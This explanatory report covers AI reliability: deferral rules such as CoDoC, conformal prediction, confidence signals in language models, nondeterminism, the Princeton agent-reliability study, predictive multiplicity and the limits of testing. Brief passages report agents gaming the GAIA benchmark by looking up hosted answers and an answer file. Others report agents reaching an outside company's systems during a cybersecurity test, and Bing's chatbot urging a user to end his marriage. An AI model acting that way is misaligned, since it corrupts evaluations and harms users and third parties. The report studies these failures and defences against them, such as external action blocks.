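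A system that is rarely right is unreliable even if its confidence scores rank its answers well. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) tested language models on the diagnosis of ultra-rare diseases. The largest, with 32 billion parameters (adjustable weights), ranked its own answers about as well as System B does, with an AUROC of 0.905. But the models' first diagnosis was right at most 5% of the time, and the tenth of answers in which they were most confident was right only 2–18% of the time. If 5% of all answers are right, at least half of the top tenth must be wrong, even in a perfect ranking. Systems that began with a search tool were right on 74–83% of their most confident tenth, so in this case better answers mattered more than better confidence scores.

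### Deferring to people who also make mistakes

Chow's rule gives every referral the same penalty, c, as if the caseworker always decided correctly. If she errs on a case with probability q, the penalty for referring it is c + q, measured in units of one error, and the system should answer if p > 1 − c − q. Suppose caseworkers get half of System B's low-confidence claims wrong because those claims are hard for everyone. The threshold then falls to 0.3, and the office does better if the system decides a claim at 54% confidence. Methods for "learning to defer" therefore estimate the accuracy of both the person and the system.

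CoDoC, a system from Google and DeepMind, decides when an AI diagnostic system should defer to a clinician. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes how it is added to an existing diagnostic system without changing it. CoDoC learns from past cases that include the diagnostic system's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the true outcome. At each level of the score, it estimates whether the clinician or the diagnostic system is more likely to be right, and it defers where the clinician is. Because cancers are rare, many different thresholds may fit a small set of past cases equally well, so CoDoC smooths its estimates to avoid choosing one that fits those cases only by chance.

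The largest test used the records of 25,856 women from two English breast-screening centres, where two readers examine each scan and a third opinion may settle disagreements. With CoDoC deferring some cases to this procedure, 68.3% of cancers were found, compared with 67.6% for the readers alone, and 96.9% of healthy women were correctly cleared, compared with 96.1%. The number of human readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7. Dvijotham and colleagues report a 25% fall in false positives, although the fall calculated from the two clearance rates is about 20%. CoDoC also deferred more often for women over 70, for whom the diagnostic system did worse, although it was not given their ages.

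Deferral did not always help. In tuberculosis screening in Dhaka, CoDoC improved three of five commercial systems but not the best two, which were much better than the radiologists. To see whether another rule could have done better, Dvijotham and colleagues tried a deferral rule that could use up to ten separate ranges of the score, and fitted it directly to the test cases. Even with that unfair advantage, the rule gained almost nothing.

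These results all come from simulations on past records, but a Swedish trial called MASAI has tested a related idea on patients. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published in January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report on 105,934 women randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or standard screening with two readers. The AI system scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read the scans scored 1–9 and two read those scored 10. Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group, with the same rate of false alarms in both. Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds were no more common in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76). According to Lund University's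 *AI support in breast cancer screening*, radiologists' reading work fell by 44%.

MASAI is strong evidence that a score can direct human attention well, but weaker evidence for letting a system decide alone, because a radiologist read every scan. The score also measured the risk of cancer, not the chance that the system was wrong. Radiologists used the system to help them spot tumours, so the extra detections may have had little to do with the sorting.

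### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets a threshold with a guarantee, even if the system's confidence scores are badly calibrated. Suppose a hospital has a classifier that gives a probability to each of several diagnoses, and the hospital wants to miss the true diagnosis at most 10% of the time.

1. The hospital collects 99 cases with known diagnoses that the developers did not use in training.
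2. For each case, it calculates a score: one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true diagnosis.
3. It sorts the 99 scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th as its threshold.
4. For a new patient, it lists every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the threshold.

The list has at least a 90% chance of containing the true diagnosis. If the new patient comes from the same source as the 99 others, her score is equally likely to hold any rank among the 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. For n cases and an acceptable miss rate α, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the lowest. The argument assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely.

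A hospital might act on lists with a single diagnosis and send longer lists to a doctor. But the 90% applies to all lists together, and single-diagnosis lists could be wrong more than one time in ten. Systems that abstain have the same problem. If a system answers 10% of questions and gets half of those wrong, it gives a wrong answer to only 5% of all questions, but someone who relies on one of its answers has a 50% chance of being misled. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) addresses this by calibrating two thresholds, one for which cases to accept and one for how long the list should be in accepted cases.

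The guarantee also does not apply to a particular patient or group. If one patient in ten is over 70, the list could contain the true diagnosis for 95% of younger patients but only 45% of older ones and still average 90%. The hospital can calibrate separately for older patients if it has enough of their cases, but it cannot do this for an individual.

The guarantee also no longer holds when the cases change, for instance because the hospital buys a new scanner. When Dvijotham and colleagues tried a breast-cancer system on a US population that was not in its training data, its accuracy fell. After they trained the deferral component on local cases, the diagnostic system and radiologists together did better than either alone, with 55% fewer human readings. But someone has to notice the change and collect cases with known outcomes, and until then the old threshold may be wrong.

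### Confidence signals from language models

A language model's confidence in an answer is harder to measure than a classifier's because the model can express the same answer in many ways. The probability the model gives to each token (chunk of text) it might generate next can help estimate its confidence, but these probabilities mix uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. A model that is confident about France's capital may still divide its probability between "Paris" and "The capital is Paris".

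Researchers can show a model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and compare the probabilities of the tokens "True" and "False". Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tried this with Qwen3-14B in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*. They measured how well the method separated correct from incorrect answers using AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC was 0.779 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, but only 0.648 on NQ-Open, another set of factual questions.

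Asking a model to state its confidence as a percentage is simpler than using token probabilities, and it works even when a company doesn't give users access to them. But the percentage is itself generated text. In the rare-disease tests of *One Score, Two Decisions*, the stated confidence of two small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, was almost useless (AUROCs of 0.571 and 0.509), while a 14-billion-parameter model reached 0.777. Training can improve the signal. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that a round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning consistently increased the share of questions that models could answer within a fixed limit on errors.

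Another way to detect likely errors is to ask a model the same question several times and measure how far its answers agree in meaning. This can expose arbitrary guesses, such as the three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai, but it requires several runs per question and misses errors that the model repeats. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, built a filter that combined agreement between three answers, stability when the question was rephrased, and overlap with the supplied text. On ten questions for which two supplied sources contradicted each other, the filter let through seven unsupported answers from each of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, because the models had consistently followed one source. A plain instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient prevented all of these errors, but it also made each model refuse one of ten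 answerable questions. The test was tiny and the models are old, but an agreement check can miss errors in the same way whenever a model has firmly learned a falsehood.

### Why models answer when they should abstain

A model may answer a question it should decline even though its internal activity contains a sign that the question has no answer. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used 1,000 questions from each of three collections: questions with no definite answer, reading exercises in which the passage may not contain the answer, and multi-step questions with a necessary document removed. Before each model generated anything, they compared its scores for two tokens, the most likely one to begin an answer and the most likely one to begin an abstention, such as "I don't know". The difference correctly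 predicted in 97.6% of cases whether the model went on to answer.

This difference also helped distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions, with an average AUROC of 0.811. Yet it still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions. To find out why, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each component of the network and found that a median of 5% of components had gates that mattered to the decision. Those that pushed towards answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that pushed towards abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the decision. Moderately amplifying these later components cut unsupported answers by about a third but also made the models decline more questions they could have answered.

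A small classifier that used the components' separate contributions was better than the models themselves at deciding whether to answer. It was correct in 81% of cases, 12 points more than the original score difference, and reduced wrongful abstentions from 32% to 13%. The gain was about 7 points on two collections that were not in its training data. These models therefore had usable information that they did not use. The study covers only questions that have no answer, or whose answer is missing from the supplied text. It does not show that a model has an internal sign of error when it gives the wrong date for a real event.

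Terven and colleagues studied wrong answers to answerable questions and compared two remedies. The first used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B to choose between giving an answer and saying "IDK". The second left the model unchanged and trained a separate selector, on 8,000 answers to 2,000 trivia questions, to judge whether each of the model's answers was right. They used Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule, rescaled so that at a confidence threshold τ, a right answer earned 1 − τ, a wrong one lost τ and an abstention earned nothing. They tested thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85 on 2,000 new questions from TriviaQA and 500 from NQ-Open. The table combines the results for both thresholds.

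| Method | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: wrong among answers | NQ-Open: answered | NQ-Open: wrong among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Reinforcement learning (four variants) | 27.5–46.3% | 22.1–31.0% | 10.0–23.4% | 48.5–58.5% |
| Model's own true/false score | 71.0% | 35.7% | 50.7% | 70.4% |
| The same score, recalibrated | 20.2% | 23.0% | 10.7% | 63.6% |
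| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 9.5% | 43.0% |

Telling the model about the threshold was not enough, since more than two in five of its trivia answers were still wrong. Recalibration corrected the model's overconfidence without changing the ranking of its answers, so far fewer doubtful answers cleared the threshold. The selector improved the ranking, raising the AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.779 to 0.852, so it could release more answers with fewer errors among them.

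The results for reinforcement learning are harder to interpret. All four variants made fewer mistakes than the untrained model, but they gave far fewer right answers. The differences between the variants changed direction from one training run to another. Terven and colleagues point to a possible difficulty with the training, which compared several responses to the same question. When all the responses were answers, the penalty τ lowered every score equally and cancelled out. They trained on only 504 questions, so a larger effort might succeed.

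The selector did not carry over well to NQ-Open. At the 0.65 threshold, only about 54% of its answers were right, and over the two thresholds it scored slightly worse than a system that always abstained. Some of the errors came from the automatic grading, which rejected right answers in unexpected wording. A review of 150 responses found 40 such cases. After these were corrected, the selector kept its advantage on TriviaQA but was not shown to be better than abstaining on NQ-Open. Both collections consist of short factual questions in English, so a modest change of material was enough to make the confidence scores misleading.

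### Confident errors on unfamiliar inputs

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a system to abstain from making a prediction. A case may be ambiguous, because similar cases in the training data had different outcomes or because the model fits that kind of case poorly. Or it may be novel, meaning unlike anything in the training data. Low confidence is a natural sign of ambiguity, but a system can be highly confident about a novel case.

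Suppose the benefits office's system has learned that fraud is more likely the more a claimant's stated income differs from the tax record. A clerk types an extra zero, which produces a difference ten times larger than any in the training data. The system extends the pattern and reports fraud with nearly 100% confidence, although its training data included no cases like this one. Raising the confidence threshold below which the office refers decisions does not help, because it would have to refer all the well-supported decisions at 95% or 99% confidence before it reached this one.

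Catching such a case requires information beyond the system's confidence score. Hendrickx and colleagues describe one option, a separate filter that compares each input with the training data and withholds unfamiliar ones before the system makes a prediction. The office can add such a filter to any system, including one it bought and cannot modify. But the filter has no information about the system's mistakes on familiar cases, and it detects only the kinds of novelty it measures. If it checks the size of every figure on a form, it will stop the mistyped income but pass a new kind of forged payslip whose figures are all in the usual range.

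## Why is the behaviour of AI systems hard to predict?

A confidence score concerns an output that a system has already produced. Before the benefits office lets an agent work on its files, it also needs to know roughly what the agent will do. People call AI systems unpredictable for four quite different reasons:

- Run-to-run variation. A caseworker submits the same file twice, and the system approves the claim once and rejects it once.
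- Sensitivity to wording. She rephrases her instruction without changing its meaning, and the result changes.
- Failures on easy tasks. The system correctly applies a complicated pension rule and then adds up three amounts wrongly.
- Unanticipated behaviour. An agent with instructions to complete missing records starts writing to claimants' employers, which nobody had thought to forbid.

These problems have different causes, so solving one may not solve the others. A system that always gives the same output for the same input may still go wrong when a claimant writes "Fri" instead of "Friday".

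### Why the same request can give different results

A language model generates text one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible token, and a separate program then picks one. The program normally picks at random, giving more likely tokens a better chance, so two runs on the same prompt soon differ. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the program always picks the most probable token, which should make every run the same, but runs often still differ.

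Part of the explanation is rounding, because computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, illustrates this with arithmetic that keeps only three digits, so that 1,230 plus 23.4 becomes 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. Since every addition may involve rounding, the order of the additions can change the total. On an ordinary computer, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

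A chip that adds the same numbers in the same order gets the same total every time, so rounding alone cannot make two runs differ. Thinking Machines Lab traced the changes in the order of addition to batching. Companies that run language models process requests from many users together in a batch, which is faster, and the software divides up the additions according to the size of the batch. That size depends on how many other people are using the service. A user who sends the same request twice to the same model may therefore get slightly different probabilities.

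The rounding differences are tiny and usually don't change which token is most probable. But if two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can reverse their order. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that the model then continues from a different token, and everything after it may be different too.

Thinking Machines Lab tested this by sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different responses, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the company switched to software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch, all 1,000 responses were identical. That software was slower, and in a separate test with a smaller model it took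 42 seconds to process 1,000 requests instead of 26.

Providers can therefore remove this variation if they accept slower service, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) notes that some serving software now includes the fix. It also cites evidence that the number and type of chips can change a model's answers and its accuracy, so an office that tests a system on one set of machines and runs it on another may see different results. Fixing the "seed", the number that starts a random number generator, is not enough because it controls the random choice of tokens but has no effect on batching, according to *The Token Not Taken* (2026). *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) reports that outputs at temperature zero still vary in both commercial services and offline tests, enough to disrupt benchmark results.

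Variation in an AI system's output is harmless when someone wants ten ideas for a poster, but it matters a great deal in decisions about people, because two claimants with identical circumstances could get different decisions.

### Why wording matters

A language model calculates its probabilities from the exact tokens it receives, with no separate stage that first reduces a request to its meaning, so "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" are different inputs. Training on large amounts of text tends to make the results for common phrasings similar, but doesn't guarantee that they will be the same. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a new wording can change which one ranks higher, as a rounding difference can, and it usually changes the probabilities much more than rounding does.

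An agent can turn a small difference of this kind into a large one. If it misreads a date in an instruction, it searches for flights on the wrong day and books one, and each of these steps is reasonable given the one before. Removing run-to-run variation does not prevent this, because a perfectly repeatable agent would book the same wrong flight every time it received that wording.

### Measuring the reliability of agents

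Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measured how much agents' behaviour varies from run to run and with changes in wording. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 (Claude 3 Haiku) and May 2026 (Gemini 3.5 Flash), on two benchmarks. The study used 165 questions from GAIA, which are simple for people in principle but require an agent to browse the web, read files and combine what it finds. The second benchmark, τ-bench, simulates airline customer service. The agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database, and it succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the study used only the remaining 26.

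The protocol had several parts.

1. Each agent attempted every task five times. The temperature was zero for models that offer the setting. Reasoning models do not, so some of their variation may come from ordinary random sampling.
2. GPT-4o rewrote each task in five ways that imitated real users, with typos, abbreviations and unfinished sentences.
3. The researchers made the agents' tools unreliable, giving each call a 20% chance of running into a fault such as a timeout or a server error. The agent could sometimes recover by trying again.
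4. They changed the format of the data and tools, for instance by renaming fields or writing dates differently.
5. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100.
6. GPT-4o read the records and looked for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount or a failure to check a customer's identity.

To measure consistency, they took the share p of an agent's runs on a task that succeeded and calculated

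outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. If the agent succeeds with probability p, two runs have the same outcome with probability p² + (1 − p)², and the score is twice that probability minus one. At p = 0.9, two runs agree 82% of the time and the score is 0.64. At p = 0.6, they agree 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses, and the score is 0.04.

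An agent can earn a high score for outcome consistency by repeatedly failing the same tasks. According to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page, the model completed only 20.5% of the τ-bench tasks but scored 0.761 on this measure. The measure also overstates consistency when there are few runs. Five runs cannot split evenly, so an agent that succeeded or failed at random would average 0.2, not 0. Scores in the study's preprint were too low because an error in the formula gave a zero to every task on which the runs were not unanimous. Four readers noticed the mistake, and the final version corrects it.

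Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an online dashboard, averages each agent's scores over the two benchmarks. The table shows the lowest and highest of the 15 scores on each measure, and the scores of the most accurate agent.

| Measure | Lowest | Highest | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
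| Accuracy kept when formats change | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy kept when wording changes | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Calibration (1 is perfect) | 0.36 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Discrimination (AUROC) | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run. They tended to use the same types of action on each run but in a different order, and the amount of computing they used varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem, so their runs can differ more. Consistency also depends on the task. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives an overall consistency score of 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other.

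Rephrasing an instruction hurt most agents' performance more than broken tools did. When the wording changed, most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because an airline agent in τ-bench has only a few valid actions, so a slight misreading can do less damage. That is encouraging for an office that can define a narrow job for its agent.

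The newer models were better calibrated, but not consistently better at predicting which tasks they would fail. This ability, called discrimination, generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the latest models. The most accurate agent in the table has an average AUROC of 0.54, so checking only the tasks on which it reported low confidence would be little better than checking tasks at random.

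Newer models broke rules much less often. The most common violations on τ-bench were wrong charges and refunds, and serious violations such as exposing someone's data were rare. The overall reliability score leaves out rule-breaking because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% could still score well on average.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability has improved only slightly over two years while accuracy has risen steadily. The dashboard supports a milder version of this claim, because the six agents with the highest overall reliability are also the six most accurate. The comparison also depends on the scales. Overall reliability ranges from 0.69 to 0.87 among the 15 agents, so even the least reliable has limited room to improve, whereas accuracy starts at 17%. The discrimination results are stronger evidence for the claim,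 because they showed no general improvement on GAIA.

The study has other limits. It covers two benchmarks, one with only 26 tasks, and uses a single scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each. The safety results depend on GPT-4o's judgements, which can be wrong. The rewritten tasks were also not always equivalent to the originals. One original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, but a sample paraphrase names Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the city.

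### Equally accurate models that disagree about the same person

Many prediction systems are perfectly consistent, but their results may still depend on chance. A fraud model with fixed weights can give a claim the same score every time, even though another equally accurate model would have scored it differently. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) calls this predictive multiplicity, which occurs when competing models for a prediction problem perform almost equally well but make conflicting predictions.

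Suppose the benefits office trains two fraud models, and each classifies 95% of the same 10,000 claims correctly, making 500 errors. The models agree on every claim if they make the same errors, but disagree on 1,000 claims, a tenth of the total, if none of their errors overlap. Accuracy is 95% in both cases, so the office cannot use it to tell which case it is in. An honest claimant could be among the 495 whom one model wrongly flags, yet be cleared by the other.

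This happens because the training problem is underspecified, meaning that the data and the training objective do not determine a single best model. Many settings of the weights fit the past claims about equally well but give different results on claims for which the data provide little guidance. The setting the office ends up with may depend on the random numbers from which training starts or the order of the examples. The result may vary even if those are kept the same. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* cites three studies in which differences in how computers carried out the training calculations produced about as much variation as a new set of random numbers.

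Two models that give the same yes-or-no answers can still assign very different risks to the same person. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives an example in which one model puts a person's risk at 9.3% and a competing model puts it at 40.0%. Both figures are below 50%, so both models predict "no". But an office that investigates everyone above 20% would investigate this person only if it used the second model.

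The problem extends to medicine. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found, across several medical tasks and types of model, that models with statistically indistinguishable performance gave different predictions for the same patients. Models with more capacity disagreed less because they were more accurate. Two models can disagree only on cases where at least one of them is wrong, so if each is 99% accurate on 10,000 cases, they can disagree on at most 200.

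An office that switched to the other model would make the same number of errors, but they would affect different people. It can instead train several models and send the claims on which they disagree to a caseworker, who can look for evidence that the data do not contain. This takes her time, and it misses every error that the models share. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* recommends that developers at least measure and report how much the models disagree, as they already do for the error rate.

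### Failures on easy tasks

A language model's success on a hard task is a poor guide to whether it can do an easy one of the same kind. People usually make this inference about each other, as when a teacher who sees a pupil solve equations does not check whether he can add. It is unreliable for models because tasks are hard for them and for people for different reasons. Counting letters, for example, is easy for a child, but a model that processes words in chunks can get it wrong. The same model may easily solve a difficult problem that closely resembles thousands of examples in its training data.

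Zhou and colleagues made this problem widely known in a 2024 paper in *Nature*, "Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable". They tested models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks such as addition and anagrams, which they graded by how hard people find them. The larger and more heavily trained models gave more right answers overall but still made errors at every level of difficulty, so a user who kept to easy questions still had to check the answers. Those models are now several generations old, and their error rates are no guide to those of current models. The paper remains important because it showed that developers have to test whether a model is reliable on easy tasks rather than assume that it is.

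Failures that look random to a user may still follow a pattern if the tasks are described in the right terms. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) replaces the single idea of difficulty with 18 scales, each for a different demand that a task can make, and provides a written rubric for rating any question on each scale. A separate program, called an assessor, uses these ratings, plus a rating of how hard the answer is to guess, to predict whether a given model will answer a particular question correctly. The paper reports that the assessor predicts well for questions it has not seen, including those from new tasks and benchmarks.

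With a method like this, the benefits office could choose in advance which cases to give its system. If the system failed mainly on claims that required long chains of arithmetic, the office could send those claims to people instead. A confidence score, by contrast, comes from the system itself and may be as faulty as its answer. But the assessor predicts only whether a system will fail, not how, which matters because a wrong total on a form does much less harm than a deleted file.

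### Behaviour nobody anticipated

AI systems sometimes behave in ways their developers had not considered, and testers can look only for behaviour they have thought of. With agents, one cause of such behaviour is that people specify a goal and leave the steps open. Another, as Rabanser and colleagues point out, is that an agent may come across web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed when designing it, so there is no fixed set of conditions in which to test it.

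The Princeton team ran into this problem in its own experiment. The GAIA benchmark is meant to test whether an agent can find and combine information, but in many cases the agent went to a website that hosted a copy of the benchmark and looked up the answers. The agents also had access to a file that contained the correct answer. Both shortcuts served the goal of answering correctly, and nothing in the setup had ruled them out. The researchers removed the answers from the file and blocked common sites that host the benchmark before producing their final results.

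Long conversations have produced surprises as well. Rabanser and colleagues recount that soon after Microsoft released a preview of its Bing chatbot in 2023, it told one user that his marriage was unhappy and urged him to end it. Microsoft then capped the length of conversations. The company could see that the trouble came in long conversations, and that a limit would make it rarer, without having to predict what the chatbot would say next.

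In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test reached the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes recent tests of this kind as containment failures, in which agents affected real systems while ordinary safeguards were weakened or switched off.

### Must people be able to foresee what a system will do?

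Some unpredictability may be unavoidable in a system that is more capable than the people who use it. In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019) argues that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its final goals. His proof is by contradiction. A person who could predict all of the system's decisions could make the same decisions herself, which would make her as intelligent as the system, but the system is by definition more intelligent than any person.

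The proof's weakest step is the inference that anyone who can predict a decision must be intelligent enough to make it. An engineer might predict a system's decision by running a copy on the same inputs, which requires a computer but no great intelligence. Variation between runs makes this harder, but not necessarily impossible. The proof also rules out only complete prediction. A clerk who could predict nine in ten of a brilliant tax adviser's recommendations would not be as good as the adviser, but those predictions may be accurate enough for planning the office's work. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which repeats the proof, accepts that statistical predictions can still be better than chance.

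Even if these objections are correct, an agent that is useful because it finds solutions its users would not have found will often produce solutions they cannot predict. This already applies to systems that outperform people in only one field, such as chess engines.

Whether that is a reason to restrict an agent depends on what its users need to know. The chess player who loses to an engine can foresee the result but none of the moves. Similarly, the benefits office may be able to rely on an agent whose actions it can't foresee, if it can put a limit on the harm. Suppose the payment software lets the agent suspend at most 50 payments a day and restores each one automatically after seven days. Then the agent can leave no more than 350 claimants without their money at any time, and the office can work this out without knowing how the agent chooses which payments to suspend.

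Pan and colleagues recommend building limits of this kind outside the agent. They argue that an organisation should describe the agent's work as carefully as it would for a junior employee, but give the agent no more authority than an untrusted computer account. Instructions alone are not enough because an agent may not follow them, so separate software must check each action and block any that the agent has no permission to take. The agent must be unable to override the block. Rabanser and colleagues discuss a similar idea, in which a small program that engineers can verify surrounds a large agent that they cannot. They regard it as an open question which properties such a program can check, how much delay is acceptable and what should happen after it blocks an action.

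The limit has to cover the harm in question, and some harms are much easier to define than others. A program can easily enforce a rule that an agent may not delete files outside one folder, but a rule against misleading claimants is harder to enforce because someone or something has to judge what each message would lead a reader to believe. The office could have a second language model do this, but Rabanser and colleagues warn that such a monitor has the same weaknesses as the agent. Fixed rules offer firmer guarantees but cover few of the failures that nobody foresaw.

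## How much can testing prove about reliability?

When no fixed rule can block a failure, an organisation has to judge the risk from how the system has behaved so far. Suppose the benefits office lets an agent update claimants' bank details, where a mistake could send someone's money to a stranger. Staff check 300 updates and find no mistakes. The agent could still make one, but the office can calculate how strong the evidence of its reliability is.

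### The rule of three

Suppose the agent gets each update wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n updates contain no mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 1%, the office would see 300 clean updates only about 5% of the time. Statisticians say that a result this unlikely rules out a value of p, and all higher values, at 95% confidence. The highest value that n clean trials leave open is the one for which

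(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if n independent trials show no failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. After 300 updates without an error, the office can claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. To claim a lower rate p, it needs about 3/p trials without an error.

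| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at one trial a minute, day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | about 5,700 years |

These are the minimum numbers of trials, and they assume that none fails. If one trial fails, supporting the same claim takes about 470 trials instead of 299.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reach a similar result by asking what an observer should believe. If a system has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the observer knows nothing else about it, they put the chance that it will run for another t hours at t₀/(t₀ + t). A system that has run for 1,000 hours therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. An observer who had good reasons to trust the system before testing can be more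 confident, but mostly because of those reasons. An observer who concludes after 1,000 hours of testing that a system will probably run for a million must have believed roughly that before the test began.

### Why aircraft software is out of reach

US guidance for civil airliners sets a target of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years with 1,000 aircraft flying day and night. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even this target allows about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Each of an aircraft's many critical systems adds its own risk.

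In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA examined two ways to avoid such long tests, one of which is to extrapolate from the progress of debugging. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers removed the first bug and on 0.08% after they removed the sixth. Butler and Finelli calculated that, if this trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, and finding the last bug would take about 340,000 years. Progress slows because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

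The other way is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version failed independently once in a million runs, two or more would fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for everyone, so one version's failure makes it more likely that another will fail too.

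A test with no joint failures can't establish that versions fail independently either. Butler and Finelli describe versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. Engineers would probably see no joint failure in 100 years of testing. If they then assumed independence, they would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

Software can still be extremely reliable. The Bell telephone switches in the United States, which contained complex software, reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990, but the engineers could be sure of this only after long use. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini add that they never proposed a fixed limit such as one failure in 10,000, although people often credit them with one. The reliability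 an organisation can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing it can do. Faster computers allow much longer simulated tests, but the main doubts are then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the results is correct.

### What else aviation relies on

Aircraft engineers make up for the limits of testing by keeping critical functions simple and separate, duplicating parts that may wear out, and changing trusted designs in small steps. Each generation of a design can then build up a service record before the next one replaces it.

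Software certification has relied mainly on good development practice. Littlewood and Strigini quote avionics guidelines that set no numerical requirement for software errors, because no available method could measure them with enough confidence. They object that good practice is weak evidence of an extremely low failure rate. If a development method has succeeded on all ten projects that used it, and nothing else is known about it, they put its chance of success on the next project at 11/12, or about 92%. Some engineers have defended the guidelines by arguing that nobody should demand a proof that nobody can give. Littlewood and Strigini reply that regulators could instead set a less demanding target and openly treat the remaining risk as a political decision.

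Some of these methods work much less well for learned systems.

- Simple design. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argue that engineers can analyse a system's reliability accurately only if it has few interacting components and they interact in simple ways. A network with billions of weights does not meet this condition, but a small program that blocks forbidden actions can.
- Change in small steps. An engineer can redesign one part of an aircraft and leave the rest alone. Retraining a model may change its output on any input, even if the new training data concern only one topic.
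- Redundancy. Spare computers protect against broken hardware as well as they do in aircraft. Several copies of one model offer little protection against its mistakes, and Pan and colleagues cite evidence that agents built on the same model often fail together. Different models may help more, but only a test can show how much.
- Service history. This carries over best, provided that the organisation keeps the same version in the same use and finds out when it fails.

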